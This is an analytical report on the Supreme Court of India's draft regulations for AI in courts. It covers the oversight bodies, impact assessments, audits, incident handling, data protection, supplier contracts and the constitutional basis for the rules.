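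## How a tool would be approved, audited and withdrawn

A party told that a court had used an AI tool would still not know whether the tool worked well. The Supreme Court of India's draft would require new bodies to examine each tool before a court used it, and again at least once a year. Regulations 22 to 34 would create these bodies, and regulations 35 to 45 contain most of the checks. Both sets build on regulation 9, a general principle that requires continuous monitoring and periodic audits of every AI system throughout its life.

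### The new bodies

| Body | Who appoints it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Apex Body | The Chief Justice of India nominates everyone except an official from the electronics and IT ministry and a professor from the National Judicial Academy | Sets minimum standards for all courts, approves tools, and decides on its committees' recommendations |
| Judicial Committee | Apex Body | Builds and deploys tools that assist judging; proposes procedural rules |
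| Case and Data Management Committee | Apex Body | Builds and deploys tools for judging and research that work with existing case-management systems |
| Technical Committee | Apex Body | Follows AI research and assesses its risks and opportunities |
| Committee on Infrastructure and Finance | Apex Body | Oversees infrastructure, budgets and spending |
| Cyber Security Committee | Apex Body | Monitors security and recommends improvements |
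| CoRE-AI (Centre of Research and Excellence on Artificial Intelligence) | Apex Body sets the number of experts | Evaluates tools, keeps a central record of them and advises the Apex Body |
| AI Committee, at the Supreme Court and each High Court | That court's Chief Justice | Approves tools, directs audits and responds to incidents |
| AI Secretariat, one for each AI Committee | The High Court's Chief Justice chooses the head; the AI Committee decides how many officers and experts it has | Supervises tests, audits suppliers' tools, records incidents and grants fast-track approvals |

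The Apex Body is meant to be permanent and full-time, but at least six of its twelve or more members would be serving judges with cases to hear. An AI Committee needs three judges and a senior member of its Secretariat. It need not include a technologist, although it may invite other Secretariat members to join. The Supreme Court's AI Committee would also serve national tribunals, so a tool for the company law tribunal in Mumbai would go to judges in New Delhi.

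The Apex Body and the Supreme Court's AI Committee can both approve tools for that court, and the draft does not specify what happens if they disagree. A High Court's AI Committee would probably approve its court's tools on its own, following the Apex Body's minimum standards.

### Assessing a transcription tool

A company offering the Karnataka High Court a tool that records witness testimony in Kannada might at present simply approach a judge or registrar and give a demonstration, according to *AI for Justice* (2026). DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab, two Indian research organisations, wrote the report for the United Nations Development Programme after interviewing judges, court staff, researchers and technology companies. *AI for Justice* found that the choice of tools often depended on individual judges and personal contacts. Formal invitations were not much more demanding. When the Karnataka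 High Court sought a translation tool in November 2024, its one-page notice required experts to check the tool's accuracy but included no safeguards against bias.

Regulation 35 would require a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment before the AI Committee could approve the tool. The assessment must cover at least:

- the tool's purpose, design and functioning
- the source, quality and representativeness of its training data
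- the risks of bias, error, hallucination and misuse in court
- its security and data protection
- its explainability and the arrangements for human review
- the procedures for reporting incidents and putting harm right

The item on training data in the Kannada tool's assessment should show which of Karnataka's districts the recordings came from, because transcription accuracy can vary widely between them.

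Regulation 35 does not specify who writes the assessment. The supplier knows how its model works, but it also wants the contract. National Law University, Jodhpur warns that suppliers could end up certifying their own products. It wants CoRE-AI or an outside panel of experts to review the assessments of high-risk tools before approval.

The list also leaves out the court. A good transcription tool will fail in a courtroom with poor microphones or frequent power cuts. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab propose that a court assess its own staff, equipment, data and rules before it considers any product. The court would need a score of at least 60 per cent and a positive answer to every essential question. It would then rate the risk of the proposed use on four levels, the highest of which rules out AI altogether. The supplier would answer a separate technical questionnaire, and a high-risk tool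 would again need about 60 per cent to proceed.

Assessing readiness first is sensible, but a total score can hide a serious weakness. For example, a supplier's excellent paperwork could offset poor accuracy in one dialect. The researchers have tested the scheme only internally and expect it to need refinement for different courts and regions.

The draft does not define how accurate or reliable a tool must be, and National Law University, Jodhpur fears that the assessment could become a formality as a result. The university proposes that CoRE-AI maintain standard tests in several Indian languages, with minimum scores that rise with the risk. Such tests would also let High Courts compare products without relying on suppliers' figures.

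The duty to require an assessment applies as soon as regulation 35 is in force, but the Appropriate Authority has six months from commencement to prescribe the format. A court that wanted a new tool in the first month would have to wait or accept an assessment in whatever form the supplier chose. The assessment would still have to cover the six compulsory topics, so the gap is only an inconvenience. A Chief Justice could close it by bringing the duty to prescribe a format into force first. But each of the 25 High Courts could still write its own format, and a supplier would then have to describe the same product differently for each.

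### Testing without consequences

Under regulation 36, the AI Committee could next order a time-limited trial of the tool in an isolated environment. The AI Secretariat would supervise the trial and measure the tool's accuracy, reliability, fairness, explainability, security and compatibility with the court's existing processes. The committee would receive the results before deciding whether to deploy the tool.

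This step is optional, but National Law University, Jodhpur would make it compulsory for high-risk tools. Its examples of bail and risk-assessment software are poorly chosen, because regulation 20 would ban such software anyway. Its other example, translation in criminal trials, supports the proposal better, as does the transcription of testimony.

During a trial, the tool may not disrupt the court's systems, and nobody may use its output in a real decision. Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction, because a realistic trial is meant to find out whether a tool causes errors or disruption in actual use. They want the draft to allow for some remaining risk and to specify who is liable for harm.

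Much of a transcription tool's performance can be tested safely, though. A stenographer could keep the official record while the tool processed the same audio separately, and testers could compare the two afterwards. The comparison would show which words the tool gets wrong, which dialects it handles poorly and how a noisy room affects it. The test could not show how carefully a tired officer would correct the tool's transcript once it became the official record, because corrections made during the test would not affect that record.

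The draft does not provide for a live pilot between the isolated trial and full use. The AI Committee could create one by attaching conditions to its approval, for example allowing the tool in three courtrooms for six months. It should set an end date and decide in advance what results would count as success. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab found that courts use "pilot" for almost anything short of full deployment, and that some pilots continued for months with no agreed end. They also warn that free pilots can make a court dependent on a supplier, which may later withdraw the tool or start charging for it.

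### Approval by bodies that also build tools

If the AI Committee is satisfied, it approves the Kannada tool in writing for a particular purpose. Under regulation 11, using the tool for anything else, such as summarising the testimony it has transcribed, would require a separate approval with recorded reasons.

Mishra and colleagues object that the same institutions would both build and regulate tools. The Apex Body has to promote AI as well as regulate it, and two of its committees have to "innovate, develop and deploy" tools. The Apex Body also sets the standards for those tools and can approve them. Mishra and colleagues want separate institutions for development and regulation, written rules on conflicts of interest, and periodic independent reviews of the whole system.

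The objection matters less for a private company's tool, because the Karnataka committee would have had no part in building it. It would matter much more if the Apex Body's Judicial Committee had built a Kannada transcription tool. The Karnataka judges would then have to assess a product made by the body that sets their minimum standards, and regulation 16(2) would require them to give written reasons if they refused it.

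Courts have good reasons to build some tools themselves. Their staff know how hearings work, and an in-house tool makes the court less dependent on a supplier. Kerala's High Court, for example, has an IT Directorate that develops tools for the High Court and the district courts. Courts could still build tools if development and approval were separated, as long as people outside the development team decided whether a tool was ready. CoRE-AI would not be independent enough to review tools built under the Apex Body, which oversees the centre. An outside panel would be better.

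### What the public could see

The court would then enter the tool in its AI Register under regulation 37. The entry would name the supplier, the approved purposes, the date of approval and any conditions, along with records of assessments, audits and incidents. Regulation 37 requires "each Court" to keep a register, and the definition of a court includes every trial court. Read literally, the rule would produce thousands of registers, many listing the same few tools. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab propose a single national register instead, with a public version that leaves out sensitive data. The national register would also cover pilots and abandoned projects, so that courts could learn from each other's failures.

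The register might not be public. Regulation 37(2) does not expressly order a court to publish anything, and it makes publication on a court's website subject to data protection, confidentiality and cyber security. National Law University, Jodhpur defends this condition because full details of a system's architecture could help an attacker. But publishing a tool's name, its purpose and the date of its last audit would carry little risk, and a litigant would need those details to ask a sensible question about the tool.

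Regulation 45 requires each High Court, tribunal and commission to publish an annual report summarising the AI systems it uses, the outcomes of audits and the incidents recorded. This duty has no confidentiality condition. The regulation does not list the Supreme Court among the bodies that must report. The Apex Body must also publish a yearly report on AI in Indian courts, but the draft does not specify what that report must contain.

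### The yearly audit

Regulation 38 would require a technical, legal and ethical audit of the Kannada tool within a year of approval and at least once a year after that. The AI Secretariat would carry out the audits because a private company supplied the tool. The results would go to the AI Committee and into the register, and under regulation 9(2) they would determine whether the court could keep using the tool.

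The draft rules require the audit to be "in-house". Reddy, in the Takshashila Institution's submission, argues that this confuses confidentiality with independence. A court has good reason to protect its systems and data, but an audit by the institution that chose the tool gives the public little assurance. Reddy would allow independent auditors who pass a security check and sign binding confidentiality agreements. If necessary, they could work inside the facility for isolated testing.

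The wording may already leave some room for outside audits. Regulation 38(2) requires in-house audits and forbids sharing source code, algorithms or datasets with an outsider "for an audit outside the Court premises". A court might argue that it could therefore invite an outside expert to inspect the tool on its premises. But "in-house" normally means that an organisation's own staff do the work, so a cautious Secretariat would not rely on that argument. The reference to premises also fits modern software badly because, as Mishra and colleagues point out, most AI systems run on cloud servers or other outside hosting. They too want independent audits under confidentiality agreements.

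To reduce the conflict, National Law University, Jodhpur proposes restricting access to source code but letting vetted firms audit how a tool behaves. An auditor could find most of the Kannada tool's faults without seeing any code, by playing recordings to it and comparing the transcripts with what witnesses said. The recordings would still need protection, since testimony can be far more sensitive than software. A court could allow recordings of closed hearings to be used only on its own machines, or have actors read invented testimony instead.

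Regulation 12(2) also supports outside scrutiny, as it requires "independent oversight" where a tool poses a higher risk to liberty, legal rights or the integrity of judicial outcomes. A tool that transcribes testimony in a murder trial surely poses such a risk. Yet the Secretariat that audits the tool also supervises its testing and supports the committee that approved it. If the Supreme Court AI Committee insists on keeping audits within the judiciary, the Secretariat of another High Court could carry them out. This would give some independence without involving a private firm, although all the High Courts would still follow the same minimum standards.

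### Whether courts have the skills

The quality of an in-house audit depends on the staff who perform it. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab report that most courts rely on a small number of staff with minimal technical qualifications. The judges on computer and AI committees often lack the expertise to identify a tool's risks. When a supplier promises not to train other models on a court's data, the court cannot check whether the supplier has kept that promise.

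Frequent transfers make this worse. The registrars in charge of administration are district judges on temporary postings, so a tool's evaluation can stall when one of them leaves. The AI Secretariats could have the same problem, because an officer of District Judge rank would head each one. Regulation 50 provides for a repository of past incidents and good practice to preserve knowledge, but staff would still have to carry out the audits.

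This evidence comes from interviews, most of them cited anonymously, and from visits to some courts. The problems it describes are believable, but it doesn't show how many courts have them. The claim about unqualified staff comes from a single interview. Courts also differ: the researchers name the High Courts of Kerala, Patna, Allahabad, Uttarakhand and Manipur as examples to follow in creating a permanent technical staff.

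The draft requires the AI Secretariat to include experts in technology and data science as well as in law and court administration. But National Law University, Jodhpur notes that the draft sets no minimum qualifications for them. Each AI Committee also decides how many experts to have, so a Secretariat whose only technical expert is a software engineer might comply.

DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab want every High Court to have permanent technical staff under a chief information or technology officer. They would also allow contract workers and outsourcing, because some people in the courts worry that permanent employees would fall behind the technology and have few chances of promotion. Funding could also be an obstacle. The e-Courts project has ₹53.57 crore for future technology in its current phase, which would be about ₹2.1 crore (21 million rupees) for each of the 25 High Courts if divided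 equally, and this has to cover tools as well as staff. State governments also fund the High Courts' technology.

The in-house rule makes any shortage of skills more serious, because a court without qualified auditors could not hire an outside firm. If the committee keeps the rule, it should at least let High Courts share a team of auditors.

### When the supplier updates the model

Suppose the Kannada tool passes its first audit, and a month later the company replaces the underlying model. The new version handles long speeches better, but it sometimes drops a short word when a witness hesitates, which can turn "I did not see him" into "I did see him".

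The draft contains no specific rule for updates to a tool after its approval. SFLC.in's *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)’* (2026), a summary of the Indian digital rights group's submission, lists the lack of a required review after updates among its main concerns. National Law University, Jodhpur calls a yearly audit "meaningless" for cloud-hosted models that their suppliers update weekly, since the court would soon be using a different system from the one it approved. If an update comes at a random point between two yearly audits, the next audit will be six months away on average. A court that records ten witnesses a day could produce more than a thousand transcripts in that time.

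The criticism is right about the missing rule, but "meaningless" is an overstatement. Regulation 9 requires continuous monitoring, the AI Committee can order more frequent audits, and an officer must certify each transcript. Any of these might catch the missing "not". Monitoring will work much better, though, if the court knows the model has changed, and the draft does not expressly require the supplier to announce an update.

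National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that suppliers give advance notice and that any material update cancel the approval until the tool passes a quick reassessment. The reassessment would use the fast track in regulation 34(4), which would not work for the Kannada tool because it covers only administrative tools that do not process the parties' personal data. Cancelling approval after every weekly update could also leave the court without a usable tool for much of the year.

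A better arrangement would let the court keep using the approved version while it tested the new one. Newer versions sometimes perform worse. ChatGPT's false citations, for example, rose between 2024 and 2025. The Secretariat could maintain a fixed set of recordings covering different dialects, short answers and hesitant speakers, and run each new version on it. If the results stayed within agreed limits, the approval would continue; otherwise, the court would refuse the update. An urgent security fix might have to be installed first and tested straight afterwards. The AI Committee could impose this as a condition of approval, without waiting for an amendment.

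### Reporting an error and switching the tool off

In the example, a stenographer notices the missing "not" while checking a transcript. Under regulation 39, the officer supervising the tool must immediately report any malfunction, error or bias "with potential legal consequences" to the AI Secretariat. The Secretariat must start remedial measures without delay, inform the AI Committee and record the incident in its database. It must also share the lessons with the other High Courts and the Apex Body. This would be valuable if several courts used the same product.

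Deciding which errors to report is harder. A transcription tool may make hundreds of mistakes in a day's testimony, and many could have legal consequences if nobody corrected them. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes three levels of severity, each with its own deadline. Errors affecting liberty, fundamental rights or judicial decisions would be critical, and technical errors without legal consequences would be minor. Sorting incidents this way would keep serious reports from getting lost among trivial ones. But a dropped "not" that the stenographer corrected could look minor, even though it is an early sign that the update has gone wrong. The Secretariat should also count ordinary corrections and investigate any sudden rise.

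The draft does not expressly require anyone to recheck earlier transcripts. If the fault began with the update, weeks of certified testimony could contain it, and some of those cases might already have ended. The AI Committee could order a search as a remedial measure, but it would need to know which version produced each transcript, and the register does not have to record version numbers. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab recommend that suppliers' audit trails record the exact version used each time, which would let the court find the affected cases and tell the parties.

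It is also not entirely clear who may suspend the tool. Regulation 21 expressly lets the AI Committee suspend a system that breaks one of the bans in regulation 20, after an enquiry. For an ordinary fault like this one, suspension would have to count as a "remedial measure". The Secretariat could probably impose it at once, and would need to because the AI Committee may meet only every three months. National Law University, Jodhpur also objects that the Apex Body has no express power to withdraw an approval or order an emergency suspension. The Apex Body can presumably withdraw an approval it has the power to give, but an express power would prevent a dispute about this while a faulty tool was still running.

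After a suspension, regulation 42 requires the Secretariat to activate the court's fall-back plan and, within 24 hours, to notify the AI Committee. Every High Court must have a plan for continuing essential work manually or by other means, and must test it periodically. The provision requiring these plans does not mention the Supreme Court.

If a tool that transcribes testimony is suspended, the obvious fallback is a stenographer, but this works only if the court still employs enough of them and they keep in practice. If a High Court had made the tool compulsory and left stenographers' posts vacant, a suspension could force judges to postpone hearings and recall witnesses. A useful test of the fallback plan would be to switch the tool off for a day and see whether hearings continued.

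The draft also does not specify how the tool would return to use. The AI Committee should at least require the company to explain the fault and the tool to pass the same recorded tests again.

### The fast track and the tools already in use

Under regulations 34(4) and 46(7), the AI Secretariat may approve some tools quickly, without the full procedure. A tool qualifies if it is purely administrative, processes no personal data of the parties, does not affect judging and works much like a tool already approved. Regulation 34(4) sets no deadline. Regulation 46(7), in the chapter on private suppliers, sets one of 30 days, but a tool would not be approved automatically if the Secretariat missed it.

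Few tools would qualify for the fast track. Software that prints cause lists or summonses would not, because it handles parties' names, which are personal data. A program that charts the backlog from anonymous totals could qualify, and so could a chatbot that only gives a court's opening hours. National Law University, Jodhpur worries that administrative tools for prioritising cases could also qualify and affect people's access to justice. The condition on personal data would exclude many of these tools, but not one that ranked cases by anonymous number. The university would limit the fast track to tools that a preliminary assessment had classified as low-risk.

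Regulation 35 makes the Appropriate Authority, not the Secretariat, responsible for impact assessments, so it is unclear whether a fast-track tool needs one. Similarity to an approved tool is a weak substitute for an assessment, because two chatbots can do the same job with very different error rates. Mishra and colleagues add that generative tools change over time, so a tool that resembled an approved one last year may no longer do so.

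Regulation 41 sets out a different process for tools that courts already use. The AI Secretariat would have a year from commencement to review them, and the Appropriate Authority would then decide what to do with any that do not comply. The draft does not expressly allow courts to keep using these tools in the meantime, but the year is presumably meant to let them do so.

The same product may need several reviews. For example, Adalat AI's transcription tool was in use in courts in nine states by December 2025. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that the Apex Body approve underlying models once and that AI Committees then approve each use, which would avoid repeated work. Local review would still be essential because courts use the same service differently. The Supreme Court uses the TERES transcription service with human checking by the supplier, while DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab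 found that Karnataka used it without that checking. Under the draft, Karnataka would need an officer to certify the transcripts.

Mishra and colleagues object that regulation 41 tests only compliance, not whether a tool has achieved anything. Some people told DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab that SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation tool, translated less accurately than a rival. SUVAS could have all the right documents and still have this problem. Mishra and colleagues want an independent, published evaluation of every existing tool before courts may continue using it. Stopping every tool until it has been evaluated would interrupt useful services, including translations that people already check. A court could instead keep using the tools and publish their error rates during the review year, starting with tools that record evidence.

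The Secretariat can review only the tools it knows about. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab heard of a judicial officer who had bought an AI tool with money meant for computer equipment, and found that court staff were already using free chatbots. Regulation 41 does not require judges or staff to report such tools, so the review should begin by asking judges and staff what they use.

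## Court data and private suppliers

The Supreme Court of India's draft includes two protections for the case papers that judges and staff put into AI tools. Regulations 10, 20(1)(a), 47 and 48 limit what anyone may do with court data, and regulation 46 lists the terms that courts must put in their contracts with private AI suppliers.

### What may happen to a case file

The draft has two overlapping categories of data. Court data is anything a court generates or possesses, including the number of cases it heard on a given day. Sensitive judicial data includes information that identifies a party, witness or lawyer, and any other information from a court process if its unauthorised disclosure may cause harm. It is unclear whether the harm condition also applies to identifying information. If it does not, a lawyer's name on a public cause list is sensitive judicial data.

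Mishra and colleagues at JNU would replace the term with "sensitive personal data or information", which section 43A of the Information Technology Act, 2000 already uses. The replacement would soon be outdated, because the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, India's general law on personal data, will delete section 43A in May 2027.

| What happens to the data | Condition | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
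| Sensitive judicial data goes to a system outside the court's control | Written authorisation from the Appropriate Authority, with technical and contractual safeguards | 48(1) and (2) |
| A private supplier's tool processes sensitive judicial data | The tool runs on the court's premises or in a "sovereign cloud" | 46(4)(j) |
| Anyone uses personal data to train, test or refine a tool | Prior approval from the Appropriate Authority, and anonymisation as far as is feasible without spoiling the data for its purpose | 20(1)(a) and 48(4) |
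| A private supplier uses any court data to retrain or modify a model | Written approval from the AI Committee | 46(4)(k) |

Suppose a High Court wants AI to summarise a divorce case file containing a medical report and bank statements. If the tool runs on the court's own server, the file does not leave the court and regulation 48(1) does not apply. Otherwise, the court's AI Committee must authorise the transfer in writing. This requirement probably covers transfers to a government data centre too, because the draft treats a system as external unless the court or the Appropriate Authority owns, manages or directly controls it.

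The draft does not define "sovereign cloud". The phrase could mean servers in India, servers that an Indian company owns, or servers beyond the reach of foreign governments. An American company's data centre in Mumbai would satisfy only the first meaning. Suppliers need to know which one applies before they can quote a price.

Regulation 48(3) also directs courts to prefer tools that need less personal data. A court should therefore choose a tool that can summarise the legal arguments without the medical report over one that needs the whole file.

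A tool can summarise a file and then discard it, but a model trained on the file may later reproduce fragments of it for other users. Regulation 20(1)(a) lists training on personal data among the "absolute" prohibitions, yet allows it with approval from the Appropriate Authority, a committee. A Chief Justice could not waive this approval, but the committee could grant it freely because the regulation sets no criteria.

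Read literally, regulation 20(1)(a) would also exclude almost every large language model. Their developers trained them on internet text, which is full of personal data, without an Indian court's prior approval. The committee presumably meant only training that courts or their suppliers carry out for court use, and it should say so.

### A sealed affidavit in a public chatbot

Suppose a clerk has to write a note on a sealed affidavit, a sworn statement that a party has filed for only the judge to read. The affidavit names a witness who fears retaliation. The clerk pastes the text into a public chatbot and asks for a one-page summary.

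The affidavit is sensitive judicial data, however that term is interpreted, and the chatbot runs on an external system. The clerk has therefore broken regulation 48(1), even if the summary is accurate and no one else reads the text. The court also has no contract with the company, so it lacks the protections in regulation 46. It cannot inspect the company's systems, and the company has not promised the court where or for how long it will store the affidavit.

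Whether the company may train a model on the affidavit depends on its terms for ordinary users and on the clerk's settings. If it does, the incident also involves regulation 20(1)(a). Regulation 21 requires a report to the AI Secretariat for every breach of regulation 20, but not for a breach of regulation 48. Under regulation 39, officers must report a malfunction, error or bias, but the chatbot worked as intended. The Secretariat has a general duty to identify data incidents, but in practice it relies on the clerk to disclose the transfer. An express duty to report any unauthorised transfer at once would be better, since the court could then ask the company to delete the conversation.

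### What the data protection Act requires of courts

Regulations 10 and 47 require court AI to comply with the data protection Act, most of which was not yet in force in early December 2026. The Central Government's notification of 13 November 2025, *G.S.R. 843(E)*, brings the Act into force in three stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions (section 2), the Data Protection Board (18 to 26), and supporting provisions such as rule-making powers (35, 38 to 43, and parts of 44) |
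| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can manage permissions to use their data (6(9) and 27(1)(d)) |
| 13 May 2027 | The main duties, individuals' rights, exemptions and penalties |

The Board is the regulator that will investigate breaches and impose penalties. *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government had still not announced any members in mid-November 2026.

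Even after May 2027, section 17(1)(b) of the Act will exempt courts from most duties when they process personal data, provided the processing is necessary for their judicial functions. A court will not need a litigant's consent and will not have to erase the data on request. The Act's limits on sending data abroad will not apply either, so the draft's hosting rule is stricter than the Act.

The court still has two duties: it must take reasonable security precautions, and it is responsible for whatever a supplier does with personal data on its behalf. A contract can make the supplier pay for a leak, but the court remains responsible under the Act.

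The exemption also removes the duty to tell the Board and every affected person about a breach. Regulation 46(6) requires a supplier to report breaches to the Appropriate Authority, but the draft does not expressly require anyone to tell the people affected, such as a witness whose statement has leaked. The committee should add a duty to tell them, because a witness who does not know about the leak cannot ask for protection.

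But the exemption covers only *necessary* processing. A court can decide a case without a public chatbot, so an incident like the clerk's would probably fall outside the exemption and trigger the duty to notify the witness. Training a company's model is also hard to describe as necessary for judging, so the court would need consent or another ground in the Act. A supplier might rely on the separate exemption for research, though it is doubtful that building a commercial product counts as research.

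The Act does not apply to personal data that someone has a legal duty to make public, which would include the names in any judgment that a court must publish. Anyone could therefore train a model on those judgments without breaking the Act. But judgments are still court data, so regulation 46(4)(k) would require the court's own supplier to ask for permission to use text that its competitors can download freely.

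### How far anonymisation protects people

The draft defines anonymisation as an irreversible process after which nobody can identify the person, even indirectly. But regulation 48(4) requires anonymisation only to the extent that the data remains useful, and the details that make a file useful are often the ones that identify people. For example, the file of a dispute about the only heart surgeon in a small town identifies the surgeon even if the name is removed.

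Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, measured this risk on court records. They used 127 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had masked names, dates, places and other identifying details. A small language model searched a collection of background documents and tried to fill in each gap. When the collection held only material such as case summaries and legal reports, the model exactly restored 6.6 per cent of the direct identifiers, such as names. When the collection also included the original judgments, the model restored 81.5 per cent.

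The higher figure measures how well a machine can connect a masked text to its source when the attacker already has the original judgment, including the names. This matters in India because courts there generally publish judgments with the parties' names, so someone with a masked affidavit could look for the published judgment in the same case. The success rate would probably be lower than 81.5 per cent, because an affidavit and a judgment would match less closely than two copies of one judgment.

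Newer models can also search the web for clues. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested several of them on synthetic interview transcripts based on real people. After software masked names and similar details, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 per cent of a sample of transcripts. The sample included only people whom models could already identify from the transcripts, and all of them had posted about themselves online, so most litigants would be harder to find. Replacing true details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy. Records altered this way could suit a translation tool, which does not need the true facts, but not a tool that has to learn how facts affect outcomes.

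Careful anonymisation does help. *Anonymity at Risk* (2023) tested language models on rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and, according to *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025), found that the risk of re-identification was low for well-anonymised cases. The Swiss court's software suggests what to hide, and people decide. In an earlier project, the researchers had raised the share of such items that the software finds from 83 to 93 per cent, leaving 7 in 100 for a person to catch. The finding of low risk is three years old, and the models have improved a great deal since.

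Mishra and colleagues want the draft to acknowledge these limits and set legal consequences for re-identifying people. Both changes are worth making, but a penalty deters only people who expect to be caught, and someone working at home can identify a witness and leave little trace. Courts should also restrict who receives even anonymised files.

### What a supplier would have to sign

Before a private company can work on court AI, the Appropriate Authority must evaluate the company's technical ability, legal compliance, ethics, data security and finances. The contract must then cover the twelve subjects in regulation 46(4). Bodies that the government owns, controls or manages do not count as private. IIT Madras, the public institute that helped build the Supreme Court's defect-checking tool, could probably avoid these terms, although regulations 20 and 48 would still apply to the data.

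Some of the terms are routine for a company that sells a general-purpose model, such as those behind popular chatbots. It could promise not to use court data for anything else, not to train on it without approval, and to report incidents. Hosting depends on how the company distributes its model. A court can download an open-weight model, whose developer has released the trained files, and run it on its own machines. The owner of a closed model controls where it runs and would have to agree to install it in the court or in an approved cloud.

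**Audit rights.** The AI Secretariat must have the right to inspect the system "and its underlying data". A company could let court staff test how its model behaves, but it would probably refuse to open its full training data, which is a trade secret. The data would also be far too large for a small Secretariat to examine. The in-house audit rule may make suppliers more willing to show the Secretariat other material.

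**Model documentation.** The contract must provide for "complete technical documentation" of the model's architecture and training data. This is the hardest term for a general-purpose supplier to meet. Releasing the model's files would not be enough, because they do not show what text the developer used to train it. Small legal technology companies that build on someone else's model would have the same difficulty, because they have not seen its training data. The committee could instead require complete documentation of whatever the supplier added, plus test results for the underlying model.

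**Indemnity.** Suppliers must indemnify the court against liability for harm caused by defects in their systems. A large company could afford this but would want a cap, which the draft neither sets nor forbids. The parties would also argue about what counts as a defect. A supplier could say that a false citation is a known limitation of language models and that the officer should have checked it. The contract should settle this, for example by setting an error rate above which the supplier pays. The indemnity would not protect litigants.

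Under regulation 46(9), if anyone develops a tool using court data or resources, the court must own it or have a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it. A company also may not claim exclusive rights over a tool developed "primarily" with judicial data or public resources. A firm that builds a citation checker from court records could accept these terms and still sell the checker elsewhere. The owner of a general-purpose model would find them much harder to accept. If the company adapts its model with a few thousand judgments, the "resulting tool" arguably includes the whole model, and the court would get permanent free use of the company's main product.

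Developers can often store what a model learns from extra training in a small separate file. A court could own this file while paying a company to use the underlying model. But the file works only with that model, so it becomes useless if the company withdraws the model. An open-weight model avoids this problem because the court keeps its own copy.

The list has no express term on deleting court data when a contract ends. The principle of data minimisation implies that a supplier should not keep the data, but a deadline and a certificate of deletion would be easier to enforce.

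### Whether to let suppliers train on court data

In the Takshashila Institution's submission, Reddy supports most of these safeguards, including the audit rights, the indemnity and the hosting rule, but objects to the combined effect of the ownership rule and the restriction on training. He argues that capable companies may decline such terms, leaving courts to choose from weaker bidders or rely on technical staff they do not have. The restriction on training may also stop tools from improving, because a model adapts to a specialised field by learning from that field's data.

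He overstates the ownership rule by calling it a "blanket" ban on exclusive rights. The draft accepts a licence in place of ownership, and the ban on exclusive rights covers only tools developed primarily with judicial data or public resources. He proposes public ownership of tools built mainly on court data and a paid licence for general models adapted to court use, which is still clearer than the draft. He also wants a fixed timetable for approving supervised training on anonymised court data. He offers no evidence that suppliers have refused the draft's terms, though there may be none yet because the draft is not in force.

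Mishra and colleagues instead want a complete ban on training outside companies' models with judicial data, anonymised or not, until the judiciary adopts a policy on who owns the data, how long courts keep it and who may reuse it. No comprehensive public policy of this kind exists. They argue that holding the data does not entitle a court to use it for whatever purpose it chooses, and that the draft ignores the interests of litigants and witnesses. They add that many records are incomplete or unrepresentative, and that a model trained on them would inherit those defects.

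Their argument about litigants is the strongest on either side. A woman who describes violence in a divorce petition does so because the court requires it, and she cannot realistically refuse. Approval by a committee of judges does not replace her consent, particularly when the anonymisation might fail and nobody can easily remove her words from a trained model.

The ban they propose is too broad, though. It covers any "externally developed" model, so a court could not adapt an open-weight model even on its own server, where no company would receive the data. The ban also has no end date, and much of the harm would fall on people whom current tools serve badly. Software that transcribes a regional dialect poorly will not improve without recordings of people who speak it.

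A court could get those recordings without using case files by paying volunteers to record speech in the local dialect. It could also let suppliers train on published judgments, and adapt open-weight models itself for work that needs real files. Until a data policy exists, the ban would then apply only to unpublished case files sent to models that a company controls, where the risk to litigants is greatest.

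## Whether the rules would bind, and what follows a breach

The Supreme Court of India's draft rules would bind a private supplier through its contract with the court. It is less clear what would bind judges, lawyers and litigants, because the draft names no constitutional or statutory power to make the regulations. Regulation 2 applies them to the Supreme Court, the High Courts and every other court, tribunal and commission that decides disputes. Eleven days after the draft came out, Dave (2026), in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts?*, asked whether it could apply to the High Courts.

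### Where the power would come from

The Supreme Court's rulings on the law bind every other court, but that does not give it administrative control over them. The Constitution divides the power to run the courts between the Supreme Court and the High Courts.

| Article | Who has the power | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The Supreme Court, with the President's approval and subject to Acts of Parliament | The Supreme Court's own practice and procedure |
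| 225 | Each High Court | Its own administration and rules of procedure |
| 227 | Each High Court | Supervision of the courts and tribunals in its territory, including general rules for court procedure |
| 235 | Each High Court | Control over the trial courts and their judges, including discipline |

Article 145 could support AI rules for the Supreme Court, although the draft provides only for a notification by the Chief Justice and does not mention the President's approval. The Article does not clearly cover any other body's procedure. Mishra and colleagues at JNU therefore find no evident legal basis for regulation 24, under which a body at the Supreme Court would set "minimum mandatory standards" for all courts.

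Tribunals are even further from the Supreme Court's rule-making power, because their procedure comes from the statutes that created them and the government generally has administrative control over them. Regulation 1(2) would let each High Court's chief justice decide when the rules take effect for tribunals in that court's jurisdiction. The National Company Law Tribunal has benches in several cities, so the rules could apply to its Mumbai bench but not to its Chennai bench.

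One way to defend the draft is to treat each High Court's notification as the source of authority. The Supreme Court would offer a text, and each High Court would adopt it under its own powers. This reading fits regulation 1(2) fairly well, but the Constitution gives the rule-making power to the High Court, not to its chief justice alone, and general rules under Article 227 need the state governor's approval. A High Court would also be accepting in advance whatever standards the Apex Body later set.

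The lack of legal authority would make little difference to trial judges, who would follow an instruction from the High Court that controls their careers. It would matter more to lawyers and litigants. If a registry rejected a petition because it had no AI declaration, the lawyer could ask a judge which law required one.

### Rules for one court and a model for the rest

Mishra and colleagues propose that the Supreme Court make rules for itself under Article 145 and publish a model for the other courts. High Courts would adopt the model under Articles 225, 227 and 235, and tribunals under their own rule-making powers. They cite as precedent the Supreme Court eCommittee's model rules for live-streaming and recording hearings.

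A High Court could change or ignore the model. But the draft already has this weakness, because regulation 1(2) sets no deadline and a chief justice could bring in the list of permitted uses without the remedies for misuse.

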